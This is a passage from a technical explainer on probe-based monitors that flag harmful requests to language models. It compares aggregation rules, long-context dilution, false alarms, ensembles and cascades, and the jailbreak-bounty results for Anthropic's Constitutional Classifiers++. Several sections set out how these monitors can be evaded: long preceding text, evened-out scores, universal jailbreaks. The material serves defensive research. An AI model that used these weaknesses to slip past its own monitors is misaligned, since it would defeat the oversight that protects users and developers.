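$$A_{t+1} = A_t + \beta_{t+1}\,(u_{t+1} - A_t)$$

Here $u_{t+1}$ is the new token's score and $\beta_{t+1}$ is its share of the total attention weight so far. Every new token that scores below the current average lowers that average. A developer can prevent this by keeping the highest average reached after any token. This works if the request comes early, but if it comes after 900,000 tokens of code, the average is already diluted when the request begins.

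The guarantee for the maximum covers only text added after the request. Earlier text can change the request's activations and prevent a peak from forming. Alfano and colleagues found that both their probes and their text monitors became less accurate at detecting harmful passages as the preceding text grew longer. The evidence for very long conversations is thin, because only 29 conversations in this comparison exceeded 128,000 tokens, and the passages also differed in content.

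The guarantee also ends when an application shortens or summarises a conversation and feeds the new version to the model. The model then computes new activations, and the monitor may lose the old peak unless it has stored it.

A running maximum also makes false alarms permanent. If a harmless sentence scores above the threshold early in a conversation, the maximum stays above it until the conversation ends. Alfano and colleagues want the score to drop again when the model refuses a harmful request or gives harmless help, so that the reply can go ahead. They therefore trained their probe on separately labelled passages and took the maximum within each passage.

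### Training on short texts, testing on a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues tested the effect of length directly. To detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, they designed two kinds of probe for long prompts. Both first use a small neural network to turn each activation $x_t$ into a shorter list of numbers $y_t$.

Their MultiMax probe has several heads. Each head $h$ has its own list of weights $v_h$, scores every token with it and keeps only the highest score. The probe adds up these maxima:

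$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{t}\,(v_h \cdot y_t)$$

Each head can pick a different token, so a probe with ten heads bases its result on at most ten tokens, however long the text is.

The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and then takes the highest of these averages. For a single head, the average for the window that ends at token $t$ is

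$$\bar{u}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j\, u_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

where $u_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its attention weight. Because the weights only have to add up within the window, text outside it cannot dilute the result. The probe smooths less than a plain rolling mean does, since one token with a very large weight can still dominate its window.

The training data consisted of 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

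The long test prompts used publicly available code. The harmless prompts combined coding questions from real users with related software projects and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The attack prompts had a harmful request at the start of a similar collection of projects, at the end, or just before the last project. The table shows the main results, along with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor.

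| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0% |
| Attention, also trained on long texts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 0% | 43.97% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0% | 82.14% |
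| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The linear probe provides the clearest evidence of dilution. Both versions learned their weights with the mean as the aggregation rule. In use, one kept the mean, while the other took the highest value of an exponential moving average that gave half its weight to the newest token. This change cut the miss rate from 99% to under 2%, so the trained weights could still detect the attacks, but averaging had obscured their signal. It also raised the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 13.55%.

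Switching an attention-trained probe to MultiMax had an even stronger effect. The switched probe missed no long attacks, but it flagged 44% of the harmless prompts. The rolling attention probe and the smaller MultiMax probe, which used windows or maxima during training as well, flagged far fewer harmless prompts. But the 20-head MultiMax probe, also trained with maxima, flagged 82% of them, so training this way does not reliably prevent false alarms.

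Kramár and colleagues introduce MultiMax as a remedy for attention probes that raise too many alarms on long texts. In their results, however, the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 88% of the attacks, which is what dilution would produce.

The rolling attention probe did roughly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash on these prompts, missing about half as many attacks but raising somewhat more false alarms. The results combine all three positions of the request, so it is unclear whether preceding code weakened the peaks. But the low overall miss rate means that most requests were detectable even when a lot of code came first.

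### Teaching an average to cope with long texts

An attention probe can also learn to handle long texts from suitable training examples, so reading peaks is not the only solution. When Kramár and colleagues included long texts in training, the probe's miss rate fell from 87.88% to 1.34% and its false-positive rate was 1.17%, both slightly better than the rolling attention probe's. The probe can apparently learn to give harmless tokens so little weight that even a million of them don't matter.

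But training on long texts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. One reason is the size of the activations. In a model with 8,192 numbers per activation, such as Llama-3.3-70B, one layer's activations for a million-token text take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The researchers could not fit the whole training set in their chips' memory, so they had to move data in and out throughout training. A developer training one probe for a major product might accept this, but it is a bigger obstacle for anyone comparing hundreds of designs.

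An automated search also produced designs that use maxima. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to improve a simple attention probe. Of the roughly 2,500 designs it produced, an early one was essentially MultiMax with an extra set of weights for combining the heads, and the best one used both the highest and the lowest value of each feature. After retraining, the best design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. Nobody had specified that the designs should use a maximum, but the search had received feedback on long texts, so it is not surprising that it found a design that suits them.

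Monitors that read peaks lose their advantage on shorter texts. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on academic classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news item, where training and test texts came from the same source. Ordinary attention scored about half a percentage point higher in AUROC than the MultiMax version. This agrees with McKenzie and colleagues' comparison and suggests that reading peaks helps mainly when a monitor is used on texts much longer than those it was trained on.

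### Harmless texts have peaks too

Harmless tokens don't affect the maximum unless one of them scores high by chance, which is more likely in a longer text. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million probability of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. A text of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm. At 900,000 tokens, the chance is 59%.

Smoothing helps a great deal with this problem. If harmless scores are independent and follow a bell curve around −1 with a standard deviation of 2, the highest score in a text of 1,000 tokens is typically about 5.5. In a million tokens it is about 8.7, above the harmful request's 8 in the earlier example. But the highest mean of ten neighbouring tokens in that longer text is only about 2, because ten stray peaks rarely occur side by side. The request still reaches 8 because it spans 20 consecutive tokens. Real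 scores are not independent or so regular, but this may explain why the rolling attention probe flagged only 10 of the 812 long harmless prompts, while MultiMax flagged 63.

The version of MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 667. Adding up 20 maxima can produce a high total even if no single passage looks dangerous, so more heads could make the problem worse. However, a rolling attention probe with 20 heads flagged 6.53% of the harmless prompts when the researchers switched it to MultiMax, so the number of heads can't be the whole explanation. Results for probes read with MultiMax also varied widely with the random starting point, so some of the jump from 7.76% to 82.14% may be due to chance.

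Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold on validation data that contained only short prompts, which put the maximum at a disadvantage. A harmless text's maximum score systematically rises with length, unlike its mean, so a threshold that suits short texts will be too low for the maximum of a long one.

Alfano and colleagues avoided much of this problem by applying their 5% limit on false alarms to whole conversations, which had a median length of about 19,000 tokens and a maximum of 221,000. The probe then flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which had 1.02 million tokens. These sessions were probably easier than the deliberately difficult conversations used to set the threshold. Still, the result suggests that a monitor can check every token of a very long session without constant false alarms if its developers choose the threshold on long texts.

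### How the weighting of errors picks the winner

No probe was best on both columns of the table, so the ranking depends on how much a false alarm counts compared with a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so a lower threshold that adds one percentage point to the false-positive rate is worthwhile only if it cuts the miss rate by more than ten points.

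A single error score combines the results on all test sets, long and short, using the same weights. Rolling attention scored 2.64%, attention 3.53%, MultiMax 5.35% and the mean 6.18%. By this measure, an attention probe that misses 88% of long attacks is better than a MultiMax probe that misses 0.4%. MultiMax scores worse because it flags 7.76% of long harmless prompts.

In an earlier version of the analysis, a false alarm counted fifty times as much as a miss, which led to higher thresholds. The rolling attention probe then flagged only 0.37% of long harmless prompts but missed 9.96% of long attacks, about three times as many as with lower thresholds. The attention probe missed 92% of long attacks, but its error score of 0.94% was almost as good as the rolling attention probe's 0.88%. Kramár and colleagues later changed the weights because the miss rates were extremely high. With such weights,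 a probe can score well while missing nearly all attacks of one kind, so developers also need to check the false-alarm and miss rates separately.

If a service receives a million long prompts a day, of which a hundred are attacks, the rates in the table imply that the attention probe would catch 12 attacks and raise no false alarms. Rolling attention would catch 97 and raise about 12,300 false alarms, or roughly 145 for each additional attack caught. MultiMax would catch between two and three more attacks than rolling attention but raise about 65,000 more false alarms, or roughly 25,000 for each additional attack. Moving from an average to a smoothed peak could be worthwhile for a service that sends alarms to a second check, as Kramár and colleagues propose, but going further to a strict maximum rarely would be.

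The other drawback is that a rolling attention head's score comes from only ten neighbouring tokens, even in a prompt of a million. Harmless text added afterwards can't lower that score, but a small change in the wording of the request might. Some attacks may never produce a strong peak. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of attacks that began innocently and became malicious over several turns. In such attacks, there may be no ten neighbouring tokens that reveal the user's intent.

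## The view that several parts of a text must agree

Harmless texts can contain peaks too. He and colleagues describe a novelist who wanted names for fictional diseases and suggested "Neo-Ebola". A probe trained with the method of Cunningham and colleagues classified the request as harmful, although the novelist had begun by mentioning the science-fiction novel. The activation for "Neo-Ebola" reflects that earlier mention, but this did not prevent the false alarm.

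A peak-based monitor is prone to false alarms from a single misleading word because it ignores the low scores around that word. Requiring several stretches of a text to support an alarm, as He and colleagues propose, should prevent these false alarms if a misleading word usually stands alone and harmful intent raises the scores of many tokens.

### One alarming word in a harmless text

He and colleagues built a test from such cases. They combined about 64 words associated with biological weapons with 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues, translations and code comments. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a prompt for each combination, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how suspicious it looked, and the researchers kept the 448 prompts with the lowest rating. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary biology tests. A language model fine-tuned to classify the text itself also did worse, so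 the weakness isn't unique to probes.

These errors are likely to affect people who work in sensitive fields the most. At the same setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 5.73% of 750 harmless questions about cybersecurity but only 0.56% of harmless coding sessions, some of which were extremely long. A text's subject therefore seems to matter more here than its length.

Some false alarms have a different cause, which a rule about agreement can't remove. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes that read only the last token of a prompt. These probes flagged 40–80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a process in Python. The researchers also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of attack prompts while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On one collection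 of these altered prompts, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B classified only 20.6% as harmless, but 96.0% after GPT-4o had rephrased them. The probe had apparently learned the typical phrasing of an attack, which runs through the whole request.

The training data probably encouraged this. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of ordinary instructions or questions, so the probe could tell them apart by vocabulary and style alone. More difficult harmless examples might have prevented some of the errors.

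Probes for deception make similar mistakes even when they average over nearly the whole reply. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a standard deception probe flagged many innocent pieces of fiction. In another example, a model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained specifically on overt lies classified it correctly. Requiring several tokens to agree can correct a few stray scores, but it doesn't help if the probe measures the wrong property throughout the text.

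### Smoothing the scores during training

Cunningham and colleagues address stray high scores while training the probe. Each training label applies to a whole exchange between a user and a model, but the probe has to score every token so that a reply can be stopped partway through. The researchers smooth the scores with a rolling mean over 16 tokens, so a lone high-scoring token has little effect. The probe therefore has to learn to give high scores to several tokens close together, which is the pattern they expect real harm to produce.

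With smoothing alone, the probe does not learn where in an exchange the harm lies. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless questions about chemistry, but one then turns to weapons while the other stays harmless. If training counts every token equally, the shared opening is labeled harmful in the first conversation and harmless in the second. The best the probe can do is assign the opening a 50% probability of harm, which is far too high for harmless chemistry questions.

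### A loss that leaves harmless openings alone

The second change concerns the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a single position, Cunningham and colleagues use the standard binary cross-entropy

$$\ell(y, p) = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and $p_t$ is the smoothed score $\bar z_t$ converted to a probability. They then weight the positions by their scores:

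$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} w_t\, \ell(y, p_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

The weights have the same form as in the softmax rule but apply to the errors rather than the scores. With the temperature $\tau$ at 1, as in their experiments, a position that scores 3 points higher than another gets about 20 times the weight.

Suppose an exchange has 100 positions. The first 90 have a smoothed score of −4, and the last 10 have a smoothed score of 3. The table shows the exchange's loss under each label.

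| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.62 | 0.08 |
| Harmless | 0.32 | 3.02 |

If the exchange is harmful, a developer wants scores like these, which are low during the opening and high once the harm begins. But with equal weights the loss is large, and almost all of it comes from the opening. Training would raise the scores there and cause false alarms in other conversations that begin the same way. With softmax weights, the 90 opening positions together have less than 1% of the weight, so the probe can score them as harmless with almost no increase in the loss.

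If the exchange is harmless, the ten high scores are a false alarm. Equal weights keep the loss small because the other 90 positions are correct. Softmax weights make the loss more than nine times as large, which reflects the harm in deployment, where one false alarm can block the rest of the reply.

The weight needs to depend on how high the score is, not simply on its distance from zero. Otherwise, a confident "harmless" score before the harm begins would also get a large weight, and training would penalise the opening again.

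Alfano and colleagues adopted this loss but applied it within each labelled passage of a conversation and treated the weights as fixed when calculating updates to the probe.

### How much the two changes help

Cunningham and colleagues tested smoothing and weighting on probes for Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At their usual false-positive rate of 0.1%, they counted the attacks that obtained harmful information without triggering an alarm. Each change alone reduced the number, and using both reduced it most. The probe with both changes let through about 1.4% of attacks when it used activations from every layer.

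Results improved as the smoothing window grew to about 16 tokens, then became worse. The softmax-weighted loss also did better than a loss based on the highest score reached so far, which adjusts the probe through only one position at a time. Cunningham and colleagues think this sometimes makes training difficult.

These results come from existing attacks, which nobody had adapted to the new probes. The new probes also still made keyword errors. The best probe let through fewer attacks than a very small language model fine-tuned as a classifier and nearly matched a larger one, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

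### Eight windows instead of one

He and colleagues attribute part of the remaining problem to the softmax weights. The softmax gives the most weight to whichever window already scores highest, so training can succeed by making a single window score very high. If one technical term separates most harmful examples from harmless ones, training puts little pressure on the probe to learn anything else.

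Their method, SC-TopK, therefore trains the probe on the mean of the eight highest window scores. If one window scores 8 and the other seven score 0, the mean is only 1, so the probe must find evidence in more than one window to score a harmful exchange highly. Eight was the best of the values the researchers tried for Llama. With four windows, isolated peaks still had too much influence, and with 16, the mean began to include irrelevant text.

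The method also adds a penalty for uneven window scores, but only on harmless exchanges. The penalty grows with the variance of the scores, so it is larger for a conversation with one sharp peak than for one with uniformly low scores. Harmful exchanges are exempt because most of their tokens are also harmless, so their scores should be uneven.

He et al. tested the exemption for harmful exchanges by applying the penalty to all exchanges. In the chemistry tests, this cancelled the penalty's benefit on Llama and made the results for the other two models worse than with no penalty. Even when applied only to harmless exchanges, the penalty reduced the variance on harmful ones, because the same probe is used for both.

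The requirement for several windows shapes the probe's weights during training, but it doesn't determine what triggers the alarm in use. He and colleagues score a conversation as it unfolds by computing an exponential moving average that gives a tenth of its weight to the newest token, and they compare its highest value with the threshold. The latest 16 tokens hold about 81% of the weight, so a single passage can still set off the alarm if its scores stay high for long enough. Detection got steadily worse as they gave the newest token more weight.

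### What He and colleagues tested

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Two test sets covered biological weapons. For chemistry, the researchers compared 895 harmful examples with 3,127 harmless ones, including real chemistry questions put to chatbots, university exam questions and requests to generate molecules. The third group was the general high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues.

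SC-TopK was compared with the mean, softmax and attention rules, the rolling attention probe of Kramár and colleagues, the method of Cunningham and colleagues, and fine-tuned language models that read the text.

He and colleagues report that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, SC-TopK improved the detection rate by 35.55% over strong streaming baselines (probes that can score a reply while the model writes it). This may be a difference in percentage points rather than a proportional increase, because the 16.80% increase they report on a second measure is the difference between 82.15% and 65.35%.

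The second measure, log-space AUROC, covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and weights the range from 0.1% to 1% as heavily as the range from 1% to 10%. This makes it more relevant to a public service than ordinary AUROC. Guessing scores about 2%. The table gives log-space AUROC in percent and shows how much each part of the method contributed.

| Training method | Biology, Llama | Biology, Qwen3 | Biology, Gemma 2 | Chemistry, Llama | Chemistry, Qwen3 | Chemistry, Gemma 2 |
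|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 56.50 | 55.23 | 73.20 | 70.11 | 68.03 | 72.41 |
| Rolling attention with penalty | 57.44 | 55.99 | 74.18 | 72.52 | 70.40 | 72.64 |
| Softmax-weighted loss | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 | 78.93 | 73.45 | 76.41 |
| Softmax-weighted loss with penalty | 68.99 | 63.20 | 72.81 | 79.30 | 74.37 | 77.29 |
| Top eight windows | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 | 80.96 | 75.52 | 77.60 |
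| Top eight windows with penalty (SC-TopK) | **82.15** | **80.47** | **84.62** | **81.68** | **76.22** | **78.14** |

Using eight windows produced most of the improvement in biology, adding 12 to 17 points to the result of the softmax-weighted loss. The penalty for peaks in harmless text added another 2 to 3 points. It also improved the other two methods in every column, which suggests that it is useful whichever rule is used.

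The gains in chemistry were much smaller. SC-TopK beat the softmax-weighted loss by 2.75 points on Llama, but its results varied by 2.56 points between training runs, so this lead is uncertain. The leads on Qwen3 (2.77 points) and Gemma 2 (1.73 points) were larger than the variation between runs. The penalty itself added between 0.5 and 0.7 points to SC-TopK, which is mostly within that variation. On the larger Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, SC-TopK beat the softmax-weighted loss by about 3.5 points.

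### Where agreement helps and where it doesn't

The large gain in biology comes mainly from one test set, Bio-Conv. On Llama, SC-TopK reached 68.29% there, compared with 53.53% for the softmax rule and 19.58% for rolling attention. On the other biology test, SC-TopK reached 96.00% and rolling attention 93.41%. The method helps most on a test where many of the alternatives do poorly, which is encouraging, but one difficult dataset is limited evidence for a general rule.

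One result on Bio-Conv also counts against the idea that agreement is essential. On Gemma 2, the plain softmax rule scored 73.14%, less than a point below SC-TopK. At a temperature of 1, that rule depends mostly on the highest-scoring tokens. But the rule needs the complete conversation, so it can't replace a monitor that runs while the reply is being written.

Using more of the text isn't always better either. On Gemma 2, the mean reached only 26.12% on Bio-Conv. When the harmless examples were real chatbot questions about chemistry, the mean scored 30.55% on Llama, compared with 63.88% for the softmax-weighted loss and 68.00% for SC-TopK. Requiring support from a limited number of passages seems to avoid some keyword errors without the dilution that makes an average perform badly on long texts.

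On the general high-stakes conversations, He and colleagues report that SC-TopK beat the softmax-weighted loss by only 0.6 points on Llama, 1.1 on Qwen3 and 0.3 on Gemma 2, although the average of their individual dataset results on Gemma 2 slightly favours the softmax-weighted loss. The attention rule beat SC-TopK on all three models, by 2.4 to 4.4 points on average. They note that these conversations average about 300 tokens, compared with roughly 3,000 in the weapons tests, and that the definition of "high-stakes" is looser. Very short prompts leave little room for separate evidence. A 23-token prompt contains only eight 16-token windows, all of which overlap.

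Which activations the probe read sometimes mattered more than how it was trained. Probes usually read the output of a whole layer, but He and colleagues also tried the separate outputs of each layer's attention part and the feed-forward network that follows it. In chemistry, reading the feed-forward output instead of the whole layer's improved SC-TopK by 12 points on Llama, 6.6 on Qwen3 and 10.9 on Gemma 2. A developer with too many false alarms might therefore gain more from changing what the probe reads than from changing how the scores combine.

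On Llama, SC-TopK nearly matched a fine-tuned language model classifier in biology (82.15% against 82.40%) but trailed it on the general conversations (66.50% against 74.00%). The probe has only about 262,000 parameters, while fine-tuning adds about 90 million to a model that already has 8 billion.

### Long expert conversations still cause false alarms

SC-TopK is meant to handle innocent prompts that contain alarming words, but its gain on the 448 prompts of this kind was modest. It beat the softmax-weighted loss by 1.53 points of AUROC on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen3, and ranked second among the methods tested on both models.

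He and colleagues acknowledge that the method remains unreliable in long professional conversations full of technical terms. These conversations can produce high scores in many places, so the passages agree even though nobody intends harm. Conversations about a computer game in which the player spreads a disease caused the same error. Most of the probes, including SC-TopK, misclassified advice on winning as advice on a real outbreak.

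These failures limit the case for requiring several passages to agree. Eight agreeing passages are strong evidence only if each could have been wrong independently of the others. In a conversation about virology, one mistaken association can raise the score of every passage, so the eighth adds little evidence beyond the first. He and colleagues suggest that future monitors combine evidence from individual passages with information about the whole conversation.

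### Could a stricter rule be easier to silence?

A rule that requires more evidence can fail to raise an alarm in more ways. If a long conversation has only one revealing phrase, the maximum score can detect it, but an average over several windows can miss it because low scores elsewhere pull the average down. Someone might also prevent the alarm by lowering only some of the high scores.

The experiments of He and colleagues can't rule this out because, apart from a test on fine-tuned models, the attacks were not designed with the probe in mind. The researchers note that an attacker who knew how the probe was trained might dilute the evidence or keep the scores even.

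The usual reply is that this objection assumes a fixed threshold. A monitor with fewer false alarms can use a lower threshold, so weaker signals are enough to trigger it. The calibration method of De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, shows why. They choose the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within a budget $\beta$:

$$\tau^*(\beta) = \min\{\tau : \text{share of harmless texts that trigger an alarm at } \tau \le \beta\}$$

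Suppose a developer requires several consecutive tokens, instead of one, to exceed the threshold. At any given threshold, this cannot increase the number of false alarms, so the lowest permissible threshold falls or stays the same. The monitor can then flag a harmful passage that has no extreme peak, but only if the passage contains a run of moderately high scores.

Research on hallucination detection provides some evidence that accumulating weaker signals can work well. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compares ways to detect when a model starts to make things up. One detector keeps a running total of the evidence and raises an alarm when the total is high enough. At the same false-alarm rate, it needed 11–13 tokens to detect a hallucination, while a linear probe that judged each token separately needed 31. These delays count only the hallucinations that were caught, and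 a false statement may affect activations differently from a harmful request. Still, the results show that requiring more evidence doesn't necessarily make an alarm slower.

The effect on speed is still uncertain for harmful intent because He and colleagues measured whether their probes separated harmful from harmless exchanges, not how early the alarm came. De Negri and colleagues tested probes that warn when a model is about to get stuck repeating itself, and found that probes with similarly high accuracy can differ greatly in how early they warn. The probes for three models all had an AUROC above 99%, but the median first alarm came 172 tokens before the repetition began in one model and 108 tokens after it began in another. A monitor that stops a harmful reply 100 tokens late may already have let the dangerous part through.

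The harmless texts determine how far the threshold can fall. If their peaks are isolated, as in the novelist's request, requiring a longer run of high scores removes many false alarms and allows a much lower threshold. If the harmless traffic includes many long conversations between experts, it also contains runs of high scores, and the threshold can hardly fall. Whether the lower threshold makes up for requiring more evidence depends on how many tokens must lose their high scores before the alarm fails.

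## The view that no single probe should decide alone

If a probe scores a text wrongly from beginning to end, no way of combining those scores will correct the error, but a second monitor with different weaknesses might. Cunningham and colleagues therefore pair their probe with a fine-tuned text classifier, which may still detect what a request is about when its wording keeps the probe's scores low.

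The simplest combination is an ensemble, in which several monitors score the same text and a rule turns their scores into one decision. A cascade uses less computation because the second monitor checks only what the first one flags.

### Why the members must make different mistakes

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful texts, and an alert from either is enough to flag a text. Together they miss only 1% of harmful texts if their misses are independent, but 10% if they both miss the same texts.

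Averaging scores depends on independence in the same way. Let each monitor's score contain a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two monitors. The error of the average of $n$ monitors then has the variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Adding monitors shrinks only the second term. With $\rho = 0.9$, ten monitors leave 91% of the original variance, and a thousand leave just over 90%. With $\rho = 0.5$, two monitors leave 75%. Adding one monitor that fails on different texts can therefore reduce variance more than adding any number of near copies.

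Several probes that read the same activations are likely to behave almost identically. They usually learn from the same labelled texts, and if the activations contain little evidence that a request is harmful, all of the probes are likely to miss it. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of each probe design. Picking the best version on validation data instead of a middling one typically lowered the error score by only 0.3 percentage points, while the best design beat the simple mean probe by 3.9 points. This is weak evidence about ensembles, however, because two probes with the same error rate can fail on different texts.

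Reading more layers does seem to add information. The best probe of Cunningham and colleagues uses the activations from every layer, and the probe let through more attacks when they gave it fewer layers. With $L$ layers, its score for token $t$ is

$$z_t = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell \cdot x_t^{(\ell)} + b$$

The probe sums one linear score per layer, so it is already a kind of ensemble whose members were trained together. But all the layers process the same text, and each builds on the one before it. If the model misunderstands a request early on, the error can affect most of the layers that follow.

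### A probe and a text classifier fail differently

Cunningham and colleagues compared the all-layer probe with two text classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from an internal model about a third the size. On their collection of recorded attacks, the probe's rank correlation with the larger classifier was lower than the smaller classifier's. The probe had learned from the same kind of data, with labels from another text classifier, so its lower correlation probably comes from reading activations instead of text.

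A low correlation isn't enough to make a good partner, because a monitor that gave out random scores would also have one. The researchers therefore tested whether averaging the scores improved detection:

$$z_{\text{ensemble}} = \alpha\, z_{\text{probe}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the probe and the larger classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly and required more computation. The researchers chose the weight $\alpha$ on the same attacks they used to report results, which makes the ensembles look slightly better than they are. Equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier, so this choice probably mattered little.

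McKenzie and colleagues found that combining a probe with a fine-tuned version of the small model Gemma-3-1B worked better than using either alone, even though the fine-tuned model did worse than the probe.

An average still depends partly on the probe's peaks. With equal weights, if the probe's score falls by 4 points because a peak disappears, the classifier's score has to be 4 points higher to make up for it. Letting either monitor raise the alarm avoids this, but the ensemble then raises the false alarms of both. In a small example of this trade-off, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) compares a monitor based on a model's internal features with a hand-written rule for the same grammatical pattern. On sentences with a new structure, both detected every case, but the internal monitor had a false-positive rate of 4% and the rule had no false positives. Requiring both to agree brought the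 rate to zero, while accepting an alarm from either left it at 4%. The rule had been tuned to these sentence structures, so it might do much worse on others.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

An earlier study from Anthropic, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, estimates that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check everything sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet increases computing costs by about 25%. In a cascade, the cost is

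$$C = C_1 + f\, C_2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the share of harmless texts that the first stage passes on. If the first stage is a probe that costs 0.1% as much as the model it guards, and the second stage costs as much as that model, passing on 5% of texts brings the total to 5.1%.

A cascade also reduces false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, calculates the effect for two stages that err independently and must both flag a text. The cascade's detection rate is the product of the two stages' detection rates, and its false-positive rate is the product of their false-positive rates.

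If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a first stage that detects 95% of harmful conversations and flags 5% of harmless ones passes on 95 harmful conversations and about 50,000 harmless ones. If the second stage detects 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and flags 2% of the harmless ones, about 90 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations remain. The share of alarms that are correct rises from 0.2% to 8.3%, but the detection rate falls from 95% to 90%.

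The reduction in false alarms disappears if the stages make the same mistakes. If the first stage also flags every harmless text that the second stage would flag, the cascade raises about 20,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. *Agentic Security* warns that stages often share mistakes when they use the same model family with different prompts. The system of Cunningham and colleagues also uses one model family, Claude, but one stage reads activations and the other reads text, so their errors may overlap less.

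Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade with a weak first stage sometimes did slightly better than their strongest classifier alone, even though they didn't average the scores. They think this happened because the errors were uncorrelated, so a cautious first stage removed more texts that would have caused false alarms than texts the classifier would have rightly flagged.

### The production system

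The final system of Cunningham and colleagues, Constitutional Classifiers++, guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes its reply. If the score crosses a first, fairly low threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

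The probe therefore affects the outcome twice. It determines whether the classifier runs on the exchange at all, and its output then has more than half of the weight in the final score.

In a month-long trial on live traffic that ended in January 2026, the system did not block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the complete system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. A probe deciding alone could not use such a low threshold.

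The researchers also paid people to find a universal jailbreak, a single way of getting past the system's safeguards that works across many questions, and to test it on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, participants found one such vulnerability. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions in that much detail.

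The table compares this with three earlier systems. Computation is relative to the oldest one.

| System | What checks the conversation | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
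| Two-stage cascade | A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | A probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The production system needs about one-eighth as much computation as the two-stage cascade and about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier.

The evidence that the system with the probe is also harder to break is much weaker, because it rests on one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. If people found vulnerabilities at random at the two-stage cascade's rate, that many attempts would turn up one or none about 48% of the time. At the last generation's rate, the figure is still about 12%. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the last generation's rate, so reading the prompt and reply together may have helped more than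 adding the probe did.

The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the two-stage cascade. The production system refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it, and a stricter system is harder to get past.

Participants in a bounty programme can miss universal jailbreaks that exist. In the programme for the two-stage cascade, no participant found one that got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. But experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools.

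### Gemini's cascade has two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues designed a cascade in which the probe can settle clear cases in both directions. If $s$ is the probe's score, the verdict is

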